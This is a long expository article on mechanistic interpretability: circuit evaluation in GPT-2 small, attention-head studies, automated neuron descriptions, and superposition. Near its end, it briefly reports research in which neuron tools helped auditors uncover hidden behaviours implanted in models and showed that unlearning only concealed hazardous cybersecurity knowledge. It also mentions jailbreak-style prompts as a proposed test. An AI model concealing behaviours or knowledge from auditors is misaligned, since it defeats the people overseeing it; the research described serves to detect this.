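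The circuit's score also depends on whether researchers average the logit differences before dividing the circuit's by the model's, or divide for each sentence and then average. Suppose the model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both pairs average 2.5, so averaging first gives a score of 100%. Dividing first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, which gives lower scores on their data. Miller and colleagues also found that individual scores varied widely, so the circuit matches the model on average but not on many single sentences. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) looked for the worst cases and found sentences from the original task, including some with romantic contexts, on which the circuit's output differed greatly from the model's.

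Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Replacing a head's output with its average over three-name sentences preserves the information that the next word should be a name, so the circuit only has to choose between names. Zero ablation removes that information too, so a circuit would also need the heads that supply it. The 87% figure therefore measures only how well the circuit accounts for the model's choice between two names.

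### Changing the prompt

If the model only discarded repeated names, it should have no way to choose between two names that both occur twice. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting sentences such as "Mary had a good day". The model then preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%, but was still usually right.

*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) tested the circuit itself on such prompts. The table gives average logit differences.

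| Prompt | Full model | Original circuit | Extended circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary" once, "John" twice | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
| Both names twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| "Mary" three times, "John" twice | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The original circuit outperformed the model because the researchers' ablation had cut the paths from the extra "Mary" to the duplicate-token heads, so those heads could detect only "John" as a repeat. In the full model, some S-inhibition heads attend to both repeated names. Nainani and colleagues restored the missing paths by adding 10 connections for each extra "Mary", without adding any heads, and the circuit then recovered a little over three quarters of the model's logit difference.

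*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) found that inhibition heads slightly lowered performance on a task about the colours of objects, and suggested that they would help if they received the right signal. For subject–verb agreement, *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) found that GPT-2 small's circuits fell into two groups with almost no overlap, depending on the sentence template.

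### What the heads pass to one another

The circuit identifies which heads communicate but says much less about the content of the vectors they exchange. Wang and colleagues separated two signals in the output of the S-inhibition heads. The token signal identifies the repeated name, and the position signal indicates where it first occurred. They patched in outputs from sentences that changed one signal or both, and found that

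logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × token

Here each signal is 1 if unchanged and −1 if it points to the other name. The token signal is 0 if it refers to an unrelated name. With both signals reversed, the formula gives −3.30, close to the measured −3.16. The negative value means that the model now prefers "John". Adding words to the start of the sentence made no difference, which suggests that the position signal encodes the distance between the two mentions of "John". The researchers did not find out how the vector represents that distance.

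The researchers also could not explain why the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John", or what the MLP layers contribute. Ablating any one MLP layer after the first did little damage, but ablating all of them lowered the logit difference to −1.1.

Later researchers examined the links between heads more closely. *Talking Heads* (2024) searched the weights for the channels through which inhibition heads influence name mover 9.9. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) split each head's query-key matrix into pairs of directions. They called the earlier outputs along these directions signals, and looked for the smallest set whose removal would stop the head from attending to a given token. A language model then read texts in which each signal was strong and wrote a short description of the signal.

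GPT-2 small uses different signals depending on the order of the names. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal described as "second item in a parallel pair", and head 9.9 attends to the name with that mark. When the answer is the first name, head 9.9 still selects it, but uses more general cues about sentence structure. This helps reconcile the reuse of heads that Nainani and colleagues observed with evidence that circuits vary between prompts.

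These descriptions are only partial. When another language model judged the descriptions for GPT-2 small, 63% matched their signals better than chance, which is a low standard. The method also stops at the MLP layers and doesn't trace what caused a layer to write a signal.

### The same heads on ordinary text

Head 10.7 lowers the logit of the correct answer on this task, but McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, found that it has a more sensible role on ordinary web text, where it suppresses predictions of words that have already appeared. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers tend to predict "love" again. Head 10.7 attends to the earlier "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. In the sentence about the drink, the name movers predict "Mary", which is already in the text, so the head suppresses it too.

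The weights support this account. When McDougall and colleagues simulated attention to each token in the vocabulary, 84.7% of tokens were among the ten that the head then suppressed most. They also built a version of the head that could do nothing except copy suppression, and measured

share explained = 1 − (change in predictions with the reduced head) / (change with the head ablated)

The reduced head preserved 76.9% of the full head's effect on the model's predictions. For instance, if ablating the head changes the predictions by 0.100 on average and substituting the reduced head changes them by 0.023, the share preserved is 77%. This is an unusually thorough account of a head in a real language model, although it does not predict exactly when or how strongly the head will act.

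Copy suppression also accounts for 39% of the self-repair on this task. Without the name movers, the model predicts "Mary" less strongly, so the negative heads suppress it less. The backup heads instead attend less to a name when the name movers are copying it, and more when the name movers are removed.

### Four heads in Claude Haiku 3.5

In May 2026, Anthropic released a tool for exploring how an attention head behaves across a large body of text. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) used it on four heads in Claude Haiku 3.5. The tool displays attention patterns and splits an attention score into interactions between learned features, a method that *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) introduced.

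The first was an induction head that matched sounds instead of tokens. At "gleam", near the end of a line of poetry, it attended to the line break after "dream". The query and key matched an "ea" sound with an "ee" sound, and the head then promoted another line break, as an ordinary induction head would.

The second head was polysemantic. Researchers already knew that it helped compute the width of a line of text by attending from one line break to the previous one. Luger and colleagues found that it also links the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776", and the pieces of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability". The head's query, key and output vectors formed a separate cluster for each behaviour. However, the researchers had to try different years to discover that the head attends strongly for 1000 to 1986 but not for later years.

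Earlier work had linked a third head to choosing answers in multiple-choice questions. On ordinary text, it seemed to have a broader role, finding and copying content that the model had marked as relevant. Its vectors formed one continuous cloud. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head has a single function, but they could not describe it precisely enough to test.

The fourth head attended between places that do not belong together. The researchers wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, although one was foreign. In 98% of cases, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the others. The head's behavior was much less clear in ordinary text. In a passage about Zambia, it attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a". The attention pattern alone did not show that an earlier head had copied information about Zambia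 to the position of "a" from the name of a Zambian charity. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention weight fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

### Features spread over several heads

Luger and colleagues want to divide an attention layer into units that each do one thing. They describe four obstacles, including that researchers do not yet know what such units look like and that one head may contain several of them. A single unit may also span several heads, which Luger and colleagues call attention superposition.

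A circuit made of whole heads, like the one in GPT-2 small, could split some behaviours across heads and merge others within one head. Suppose one head copies both surnames and cities, while a second copies surnames and suppresses cities to the same degree. Together they copy only surnames, because their effects on cities cancel. Someone who studied either head alone would wrongly conclude that the model copies or suppresses cities.

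In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues made attention superposition a research priority, partly because it occurs in a toy model. But Luger and colleagues know of no confirmed example in a real language model. A polysemantic head isn't evidence of it either, because a head can write each of its behaviours to a different direction in the residual stream, where later layers can distinguish them. This differs from a neuron, which always writes along the same direction, so later layers need other neurons to determine which of its meanings applies.

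That flexibility creates the fourth obstacle. Even a unit with a single function might compare and write vectors along dozens of directions at once, and researchers have little experience describing such units. In June 2026, Lin and Chanin gave them more to study by making the tool available for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models (*HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, 2026).

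## Describing every neuron in a language model

Researchers can examine a few dozen attention heads by hand, but a model has far more neurons than heads. GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, has 1,200 heads and 307,200 neurons. In 2023, OpenAI researchers used GPT-4 to write a short description of each of those neurons.

A neuron might be easy to understand in several ways. It might have one trigger, so that only one kind of text activates it. It might have one effect, so that its output always changes the prediction in the same way. Or its activations on new text might be predictable from a description, even one that has to list several triggers. A neuron can have one of these properties without the others. For example, a neuron that is active on both cooking verbs and dates has two triggers, but a description that mentions both could still predict its activations well. That description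 would not show how the neuron affects the prediction of the next word.

### One coordinate, three apparent meanings

Researchers usually start from the texts that activate a neuron most, so the result depends on which texts they search. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed how misleading this can be in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They ran BERT on 624,712 sentences from four collections: Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia text, and novels. Their "neurons" were the 768 coordinates of the final vector that BERT produces for a whole sentence, not the hidden units of an MLP layer.

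On the Quora questions, coordinate 221 was highest for questions about the meaning of a song. On one of the Wikipedia sets, its top sentences described historical events and began with a date. In the novels, its top sentences described people handling objects, such as someone taking a business card from a pocket. Anyone who searched only one collection would have found a clear pattern and probably stopped looking.

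Coordinate 221 was not unusual, as coordinates had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections. Two annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether a set contained top sentences or random ones. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets from single coordinates, 82% of the sets from random directions, and 14% of the sets of random sentences. Because random directions produced patterns about as often as single coordinates did, a shared pattern is not evidence that a coordinate has a special role.

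Bolukbasi and colleagues traced the illusion to three causes. First, each collection occupies its own region of BERT's vector space, so the top sentences from different collections come from different regions. Second, BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, so the top ten sentences in any direction are often neighbours that share a topic, even if the topic has nothing to do with the direction. Third, some annotators saw patterns much more readily than others.

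An invented two-dimensional example shows how the first two causes work together. Suppose that in the Quora set, questions about songs have vectors close to (3, 1), and all other questions have a lower first coordinate. In the Wikipedia set, sentences about battles have vectors close to (3, −2), and all other sentences have a lower first coordinate. The first coordinate then seems to detect songs in one set and battles in the other, but increasing it from an arbitrary starting point leads to neither topic.

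Some directions did have a stable meaning. The researchers sorted each collection's sentences into five groups by their value on a coordinate, then checked whether a given word's frequency rose or fell steadily across the groups. Within a single collection, this happened for 23% to 30% of word-coordinate pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. It happened in all four collections for only 1.9% of pairs. That is still far more than chance would produce, but most of the relationships found in one collection did not hold in all four.

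MLP neurons might be less prone to this problem, because the nonlinearity makes features more likely to align with individual neurons. But it can affect any method that relies on top-activating examples, including OpenAI's.

### Explain, simulate and score

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used three steps for each neuron:

1. **Explain.** They ran GPT-2 XL on tens of thousands of text excerpts and recorded the neuron's activation at every token. They gave GPT-4 excerpts on which the neuron was most active, along with the activations, and asked what the neuron responds to.
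2. **Simulate.** GPT-4 then received only the description and some text, and predicted the neuron's activation at each token.
3. **Score.** The score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activations. It is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a useless description.

Suppose a neuron's description is "days of the week", and its real activations on "We met Monday morning" are 0, 0, 8 and 2. If GPT-4 predicts 0, 0, 10 and 0, the correlation is 0.97, although the description does not account for the weak activation on "morning". The score would be the same if GPT-4 had predicted 5 for "Monday", because correlation ignores scale.

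The score also depends on the choice of text. Most neurons are rarely active, so a few random excerpts may contain almost no activations to predict. Bills and colleagues therefore also reported scores on a mix of top-activating and random excerpts.

They had a second score that tests how well the description captures the neuron's role in the model. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, explain it in their university course notes. While GPT-2 XL runs, the researchers replace the neuron's activations with the simulated ones and measure how much the model's predictions change:

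ablation score = 1 − (change with simulated activations) / (change with the neuron's average activation)

For example, if inserting the average changes the predictions by 0.10 and inserting the simulation changes them by 0.04, the score is 0.6. This calculation takes a lot of compute, so Bills and colleagues mostly used the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute. They also confirmed that people preferred higher-scoring descriptions.

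### Mostly low scores

More than 1,000 of the 307,200 descriptions scored at least 0.8, but OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement that the vast majority scored poorly. It also said that most of the neurons with good descriptions were "not very interesting". Scores were lower in later layers. They also fell sharply for larger models, possibly because later layers are harder to explain.

A low score has several possible causes. The neuron may be polysemantic, so that no short description fits it. GPT-4 may have missed a pattern that a person would have seen, since its descriptions were worse than those written by people. Or the description may be right but the simulation poor. Scores improved when the researchers used a more capable model as the explainer, had GPT-4 generate counterexamples and revise its descriptions, or studied a model with a different activation function.

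Bills and colleagues also tried to find directions that are easier to describe than single neurons. They started from a random direction in layer 10, had GPT-4 describe it, adjusted the direction to fit the description better, and repeated the process. According to Atkinson and Feucht, the resulting directions averaged 0.718 on the mixture of top and random excerpts, while the neurons in that layer averaged 0.147. GPT-4 could therefore describe some directions in the network well. The comparison favours the directions, though, because the procedure adjusted only them to raise their scores.

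OpenAI's team acknowledged that the descriptions have limits. A neuron might represent a concept for which people have no word. The descriptions cover only what activates a neuron, not what the neuron then does. In OpenAI's example, a neuron that is active on full stops could make a capital letter more likely at the start of the next word, or it could help the model count sentences. Because a description only summarises a correlation, even a high-scoring description could fail on unfamiliar kinds of text.

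### Testing the best descriptions

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, checked 300 of the roughly 1,700 descriptions that had scored at least 0.8. For each one, they had another language model list 20 words or phrases that fit the description and put each in a sentence. They also searched a large body of text for other tokens that activated the neuron, and checked whether those fit. This gave two measures:

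precision = share of the matching words that activate the neuron

recall = share of the activating words that match the description

Precision averaged 0.64 and recall 0.50, so even the best descriptions often failed. One neuron described as responding to days of the week was active in a sentence about Wednesday but not in one about Thursday, and it was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia. Among these 300 neurons, a higher score from GPT-4 was not associated with better results on the new test.

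The test is strict because it counts any activation above zero, however weak, so a description could fit all of a neuron's strong activations and still have low recall. But this does not explain why a neuron fails to activate on words that match its description.

Huang and colleagues show with an example how a wrong description can get a perfect score from GPT-4. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000", but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The error shows up only if one of the scoring excerpts contains "2001". GPT-4's score used five top excerpts, none of which would be about 2001, and five random ones. If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the chance of finding it among five random excerpts is

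1 − 0.999⁵ ≈ 0.5%

A test that deliberately includes both years would find the error immediately, and precision would be 0.5.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons affect the output as their descriptions suggest. If a neuron represents years, inserting its activation from another sentence into "The year after 2023 is" should change the answer. They found no evidence of such effects, which counts against treating a description of what triggers a neuron as an account of what the neuron does. A neuron could still make a smaller contribution, because the model may spread information about the year over many neurons, and changing one may not be enough to change the answer.

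### Descriptions in 2026

By 2026, most tools for interpreting language models relied on learned directions instead of neurons. Several groups then returned to neurons with better methods. Nick Cammarata, who had worked on the OpenAI project before moving to Goodfire, argued in an October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, that neurons are much easier to understand than the field had assumed.

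In November, Goodfire followed with a technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model with 35 billion parameters. The company sells interpretability products, so it has a commercial interest in showing that models can be understood.

Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, so each of its MLP layers consists of many small MLPs, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. In each layer, the selected experts have 4,096 neurons in total. Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 activations that were largest in absolute value at each token and set the other 92.2% to zero. This raised the model's loss by 2.9%. If the loss started at 2, for example, it would rise to 2.058, which corresponds to a drop of about 6% in the typical probability of the correct token.

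This result makes the neurons easier to describe, though it doesn't show what they respond to. A description can leave out most of the weak activations without missing much that affects the model's behavior, whereas in 2023 it had to account for them too.

To find out how many functions a neuron has, the team traced which earlier neurons activate it and which later neurons use its output. They then grouped the neuron's activations by these connections and called each group a mode. Most neurons had a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of the neuron's causal importance. Others were polysemantic, such as a neuron for Colorado that also had a rare mode for tornadoes.

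Tigges and colleagues argue that a neuron that activates on texts about apparently unrelated subjects may be serving the same computational purpose in all of them. Their method would give such a neuron a single mode, although a researcher who sorted the texts by topic might call it polysemantic.

They also had AI agents experiment on individual neurons and write descriptions, which they tested in several ways:

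- **Detection.** Another model used the description to judge whether a passage would activate the neuron. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- **Simulation.** A model predicted the neuron's strong activations token by token. Inserting these predictions repaired 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron, as a share of the most that could be repaired. For example, if ablation raised the loss by 0.10 and the best possible replacement undid 0.08 of that, the predictions would undo about 0.058.
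- **Writing new text.** The descriptions helped a model write passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% figure comes from an easy comparison. Random text is rarely related to a neuron's description, so even an overly broad description can score well. In Huang and colleagues' example, the description "the years 2000 and 2001" would separate passages about 2000 from random ones almost perfectly. A harder test would use passages that fit the description but might not activate the neuron. The simulation result is stronger evidence because it measures whether the description's details make a difference to the model, though only where activations are high.

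These figures aren't directly comparable with OpenAI's correlation scores, because the model under study, the tools used to write the descriptions and the tests have all changed since 2023. The better results may therefore come partly from better explainers and from ignoring weak activations, not only from neurons that are easier to understand.

The choice of text also still matters. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to Goodfire, the pseudonymous writer testingthewaters (2026) asked which prompts and documents the results were based on. The writer argued that interpretability is most useful when a model behaves unexpectedly, so a good explanation should work in unfamiliar situations. The reply suggested tests with gibberish, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, and invented patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. Bolukbasi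 and colleagues had found that the apparent meaning of a coordinate could change even when they used only ordinary sentences.

### A smaller share but a larger number

Goodfire's figure of 92.2% comes from one model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous group inneratom-ai (2026) ran a similar test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The group fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep at each token. Seventeen of the models were dense, meaning they had no separate experts and used all their neurons for every token.

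In all four families of dense models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the number of neurons they needed rose:

| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
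| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The number of neurons needed can rise while the share needed falls because the total number of neurons grows faster. The smallest Gemma 3 model has about 37,000 neurons and the largest has about 1.3 million, 36 times as many. The share needed falls by less than half, so the number needed rises about twentyfold.

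For someone who wants to read everything that contributes to a prediction, the number of contributing neurons matters more than their share. In the largest Gemma 3 model, that person would have to read up to 286,000 descriptions for a single token. A narrow question may require far fewer. Arora and colleagues found that roughly 100 neurons controlled verb agreement, and that neurons are as sparse a basis as the directions that sparse autoencoders learn.

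inneratom-ai also found that Goodfire's test had left one part of each MLP layer intact. Besides the experts that the router chooses, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a shared expert that processes every token. When the group counted this expert's neurons as well, Goodfire's rule kept about 18% of the active neurons, not 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together was more efficient, and the model then needed 12% to stay within the same loss.

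The router may also make neurons look more specialised than they are. A neuron in an expert processes only the tokens that the router sends to that expert, and these may already be similar. In two other mixture-of-experts models, the group sorted the tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router. The neurons looked almost as selective on these clusters, so much of their apparent specialisation came from the sorting. The group has not run this check on Goodfire's model, where the router's choice depends much less on the token's identity.

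### What a neuron adds to the stream

Most attempts to describe neurons began with what activates them. A neuron's effect may be simpler, because the neuron always adds or subtracts a multiple of the same vector. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) therefore studied what neurons write to the residual stream. Shone did the work in the Anthropic Fellows Program, and Dunlap is at Anthropic.

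The J-lens estimates which tokens a neuron's output vector makes more likely. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one neuron in layer 28 promotes "John" in two unrelated prompts, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the other about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of the neuron's triggers did not mention "John". The neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it promotes the name by subtracting its output vector.

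Someone who looked only at the triggers would probably call this neuron polysemantic, although it has the same effect both times. But the effect is the same only at the level of words, since the two Johns are different and the neuron's output does not distinguish them.

Shone and Dunlap used this approach to test three common objections to studying neurons. The first is that a neuron often responds to several unrelated things. They found that neurons added two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This measure allows a neuron to respond to unrelated things in different texts, as long as its output promotes a single concept each time.

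Another objection is that a direction's meaning changes from layer to layer, so a vector that promotes "John" in one layer would do something else in another. This would make neurons in different layers hard to compare. Shone and Dunlap tested this by moving neurons' outputs to other layers, and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Belrose and colleagues had found that the residual stream's coordinates drift with depth, which made the logit lens unreliable in some models. The two results are compatible if the drift is small over most of the network or affects some layers much more than others.

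The third objection is that models spread facts over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap confirmed this by finding that they usually had to switch off many neurons before the model got a fact wrong. But the neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact. This is more encouraging than the result of Nanda and colleagues, who tried to explain how Pythia recalls an athlete's sport and found that most of the neurons had no clear role. However, Shone and Dunlap answered a different question, because knowing that several neurons promote concepts related to basketball does not explain how they recognise Michael Jordan's name.

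All the readings of neurons' effects depend on the J-lens. The lens reads only single tokens, so a neuron that appears to have one effect might also have a second that takes several words to express. The lens can also be noisy. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, trace the noise to some of the text positions included in its average. Their improved version sorts activations into clusters and mostly discards the clusters that give poor readings. It found the intermediate concepts in a model's reasoning more reliably than the original.

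If neurons have recognisable triggers and effects, researchers should be able to use them without training another tool. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, describe a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector" because it adds a fixed vector to the residual stream only in certain contexts. They used a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to choose neurons based on the passages that activated them most strongly, automated descriptions and J-lens readings.

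The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. When the researchers used the neurons' output vectors to steer a model's behaviour, the vectors worked about as well as trained methods.

Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models after additional training. In another test, Shone and Dunlap examined models trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the training methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and the neurons helped explain how they hid it.

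## Superposition: an explanation for neurons with several meanings

The best-known polysemantic neuron is in InceptionV1, a network that Google researchers introduced in 2014 to sort photographs into categories such as dog breeds and vehicles. In *Zoom In* (2020), an essay on how such networks work, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues reported that the neuron responded to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. To see what it detected, they generated images that activated it strongly. Some showed a cat's eyes and whiskers and others showed shiny car parts, so the researchers concluded that the neuron was not responding to something cats and cars have in common.

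In the essay, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues also suggested why a network might mix unrelated things in one neuron. In one layer of InceptionV1, a neuron detected cars by combining windows, wheels and bodywork. The next layer did not seem to have a dedicated car neuron. Instead, the car neuron connected to several neurons that mainly detected dogs. They called this arrangement superposition and suggested that it saves neurons. Dogs and cars rarely appear in the same place, so later layers could usually distinguish them.

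### Five features in two dimensions

In 2022, researchers at Anthropic and Harvard built toy models of superposition, in which they knew every feature in advance. Each input x is a list of feature values. A value is zero with a fixed probability, called the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network has to compress the list into a vector h with fewer dimensions than there are features, and then recover the original values:

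h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction in which the network stores one feature. Wᵀ is the same matrix with its rows and columns swapped, so the network reads a feature by taking the dot product of h with that feature's direction. The constants in b can cancel small errors. Training minimises

loss = average of Σ I(i) × (x(i) − x′(i))²

where I(i) is the importance of feature i. In a language model, an important feature would be one that helps a lot with predicting the next token.

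The researchers gave a network five features of decreasing importance and two dimensions to store them in. The result depended on how often the features were zero.

| Sparsity | Features stored | Arrangement of their directions |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 | At right angles |
| 80% | 4 | Two pairs at right angles, with opposite directions within each pair |
| 90% | 5 | A pentagon |

When every feature was always present, the network represented only the two most important features, each in its own dimension. As features became rarer, it stored more of them in overlapping directions.

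The smallest possible case shows why. Suppose two equally important features share one dimension. Each has the value 1 with probability p, independently of the other, and is otherwise 0. The network has no biases and stores the features with opposite signs:

h = x₁ − x₂, x₁′ = ReLU(h), x₂′ = ReLU(−h)

If only the first feature is present, h is 1 and the network correctly recovers (1, 0). If only the second is present, h is −1 and the network correctly recovers (0, 1). The network fails only when both are present, because they cancel and it recovers (0, 0). This gives a squared error of 2 with probability p², so the average error from sharing is 2p². Alternatively, the network could store the first feature perfectly and drop the second, for an average error of p. At p = 0.05, the average error is 0.005 with sharing and 0.05 with dropping a feature. Sharing is better whenever p is below 0.5.

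This threshold depends on the features' importance. If the second feature has an importance of only 0.1, sharing gives a loss of 1.1p² and dropping that feature gives a loss of 0.1p, so sharing is better only when p is below about 0.09. Storing a minor feature at the risk of damaging an important one is therefore worthwhile only if the two rarely occur together.

The ReLU is essential too. Without it, the network would recover (1, −1) when only the first feature is present. The average loss from sharing would rise to 2p, which is always worse than dropping a feature. This is why the toy models without a ReLU never showed superposition.

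With 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the feature directions settled into regular shapes. Some features formed opposite pairs (two features in one dimension), others triangles (three in two), tetrahedra (four in three) or pentagons (five in two). Over a wide range of sparsity, the network stayed close to two features per dimension, rather than packing in steadily more as sparsity rose.

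The number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit in a space grows exponentially with its number of dimensions. GPT-2 small's residual stream has 768 dimensions, so at most 768 directions in it can be exactly perpendicular to one another. But two random directions in it typically have a cosine of about 0.04 or less in absolute value, so reading one feature picks up only a few percent of the other.

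In these models h has no nonlinearity, so its coordinates are more like those of the residual stream than like neurons. The researchers therefore also trained a version with a ReLU on h. Each neuron represented one feature when features were common, but when features were rare, neurons represented several unrelated ones, as the cat-and-car neuron seemed to. The toy models show that superposition can be the best solution for a network, but not whether language models use it.

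### An activation function that hid features

Elhage, Hume and colleagues tried to discourage superposition in language models in *Softmax Linear Units* (2022). They replaced the usual activation function of the MLP layers with one they called SoLU:

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

The softmax runs over all neurons in the layer, so strongly active neurons suppress weaker ones. With four neurons, the inputs (4, 0, 0, 0) become about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), and (1, 1, 1, 1) becomes (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). A feature that relies on one neuron passes through almost unchanged, while a feature spread over four loses three quarters of its strength.

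SoLU appeared to make neurons easier to interpret. People looked at the texts that most activated each neuron, without knowing which model it came from. They quickly found a plausible explanation for 60% of neurons in models with SoLU, compared with 35% in ordinary models. The gain was smaller in the largest models.

However, SoLU alone made the models worse at predicting text. The researchers restored performance by adding a layer normalisation after it. If no neuron is strongly active, this rescaling makes the small activations large again, so a feature spread over many neurons can survive. Elhage, Hume and colleagues found signs that the models kept some features this way. SoLU may therefore have made some features easier to read while hiding others in weak activations, which someone would miss by reading only the texts that activate each neuron most strongly.

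The loss of performance with SoLU suggests that the models needed the features it suppressed, as the superposition hypothesis predicts. If polysemantic neurons were just an accident of the activation function, removing them should not have reduced performance. This evidence is indirect, because a new activation function can also harm a model in other ways.

### Probes with a limited number of neurons

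Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues looked for superposition more directly in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023). They trained probes for more than 100 features on seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and limited each probe to k neurons. If a probe with one neuron does almost as well as a probe with many, the model may have a dedicated neuron for the feature. If accuracy keeps rising with k, the feature is spread across several neurons.

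Some neurons in the middle layers seemed dedicated to a single context, such as French text. In early layers, the model used several neurons to recognise a phrase such as "social security", and each of them also responded to many unrelated phrases.

Neurons with several meanings can still identify a phrase in combination. Suppose neuron A has an activation of 1 on "social security" and "chess club", and neuron B has an activation of 1 on "social security" and "blood pressure". Neither neuron alone identifies "social security", but their activations sum to 2 only for that phrase. With many neurons, a layer could distinguish far more phrases than it has neurons, as long as few of those phrases are present at once.

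Superposition in the early layers should look like this, and English has far more common phrases than these layers have neurons. But these probes, like any others, may detect a combination of neurons that the model never uses.

### Other reasons for several meanings

Superposition is only one possible cause of the polysemantic neurons that researchers observe. A network might have enough neurons for all its features and still not give each feature its own neuron. Training encourages features to line up with neurons partly because mixing several features in one neuron causes errors when they occur together. If they rarely occur together, that pressure is weak, and chance or other aspects of training may determine which neurons represent them.

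The calculation itself can also require mixed neurons. A network that multiplies two numbers can use the identity

xy = (x + y)² / 4 − (x − y)² / 4

and approximate each square with ReLU neurons. For x = 3 and y = 1, this gives 4 − 1 = 3. The neurons that compute the first square are active when either number is large, so they would look polysemantic to someone who varied x and y separately. But the network isn't storing more features than it has dimensions, because the problem has only two.

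A neuron may sometimes seem to have several meanings because the observer lacks the concept that unites them. For example, a neuron that tracked the entropy of a physical system would respond when a gas heats up and when two gases mix. Someone who had never studied thermodynamics might think these were two unrelated meanings.

If a model has fewer features than dimensions and stores them at right angles, researchers can in principle find a rotation that gives each feature its own axis. No such rotation exists when there are more features than dimensions, so a method that separates features in the first case may fail on superposition.

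### A second look at the cat-and-car neuron

In October 2026, Cammarata argued that the original examples, which he had helped publish, were errors. He now thinks the cat-and-car neuron responded to a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. This contradicts the 2020 essay, which had rejected a shared feature as the explanation.

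Cammarata also reinterpreted the circuit that seemed to spread a car feature over dog neurons. If the network had stored the car feature there, some later neuron should recover it from that combination, but he found none that did. He attributes the connections to ordinary generalisation and composition. He says this was the only circuit of its kind he saw, and he knows of no other published example.

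Cammarata's main experiment was to retrain InceptionV1 with architectural improvements that have since become common, keeping the model's size and training data the same. Almost no neurons in the original model's final layer were easy to interpret, which had seemed to be strong evidence of superposition. He blames the original architecture, which made learning difficult in the later layers, and weak interpretability tools, which made those layers seem even harder to interpret. In the retrained model, he found 99% to 100% of the final layer's neurons easy to interpret.

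He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If a network combines unrelated features when it runs out of room, the smallest versions should have had the most confusing neurons. Instead, their neurons represented broader categories. A small model had one neuron for many kinds of car, and larger models had separate neurons for specific kinds.

This is good evidence that superposition was the wrong explanation for the final layer of InceptionV1. It is weaker evidence about language models, which have to represent many more features than an image classifier with 1,000 categories. Many of those features are also very rare, and in the toy models it was rare features that led to superposition.

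### Neurons that grow offshoots

Cammarata proposes that most language model neurons with apparently unrelated meanings result from what he calls recursive generalisation. In this process, a neuron extends during training from its original meaning to a related one, and from there to another. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might find no link between the first meaning and the last, although each step made sense.

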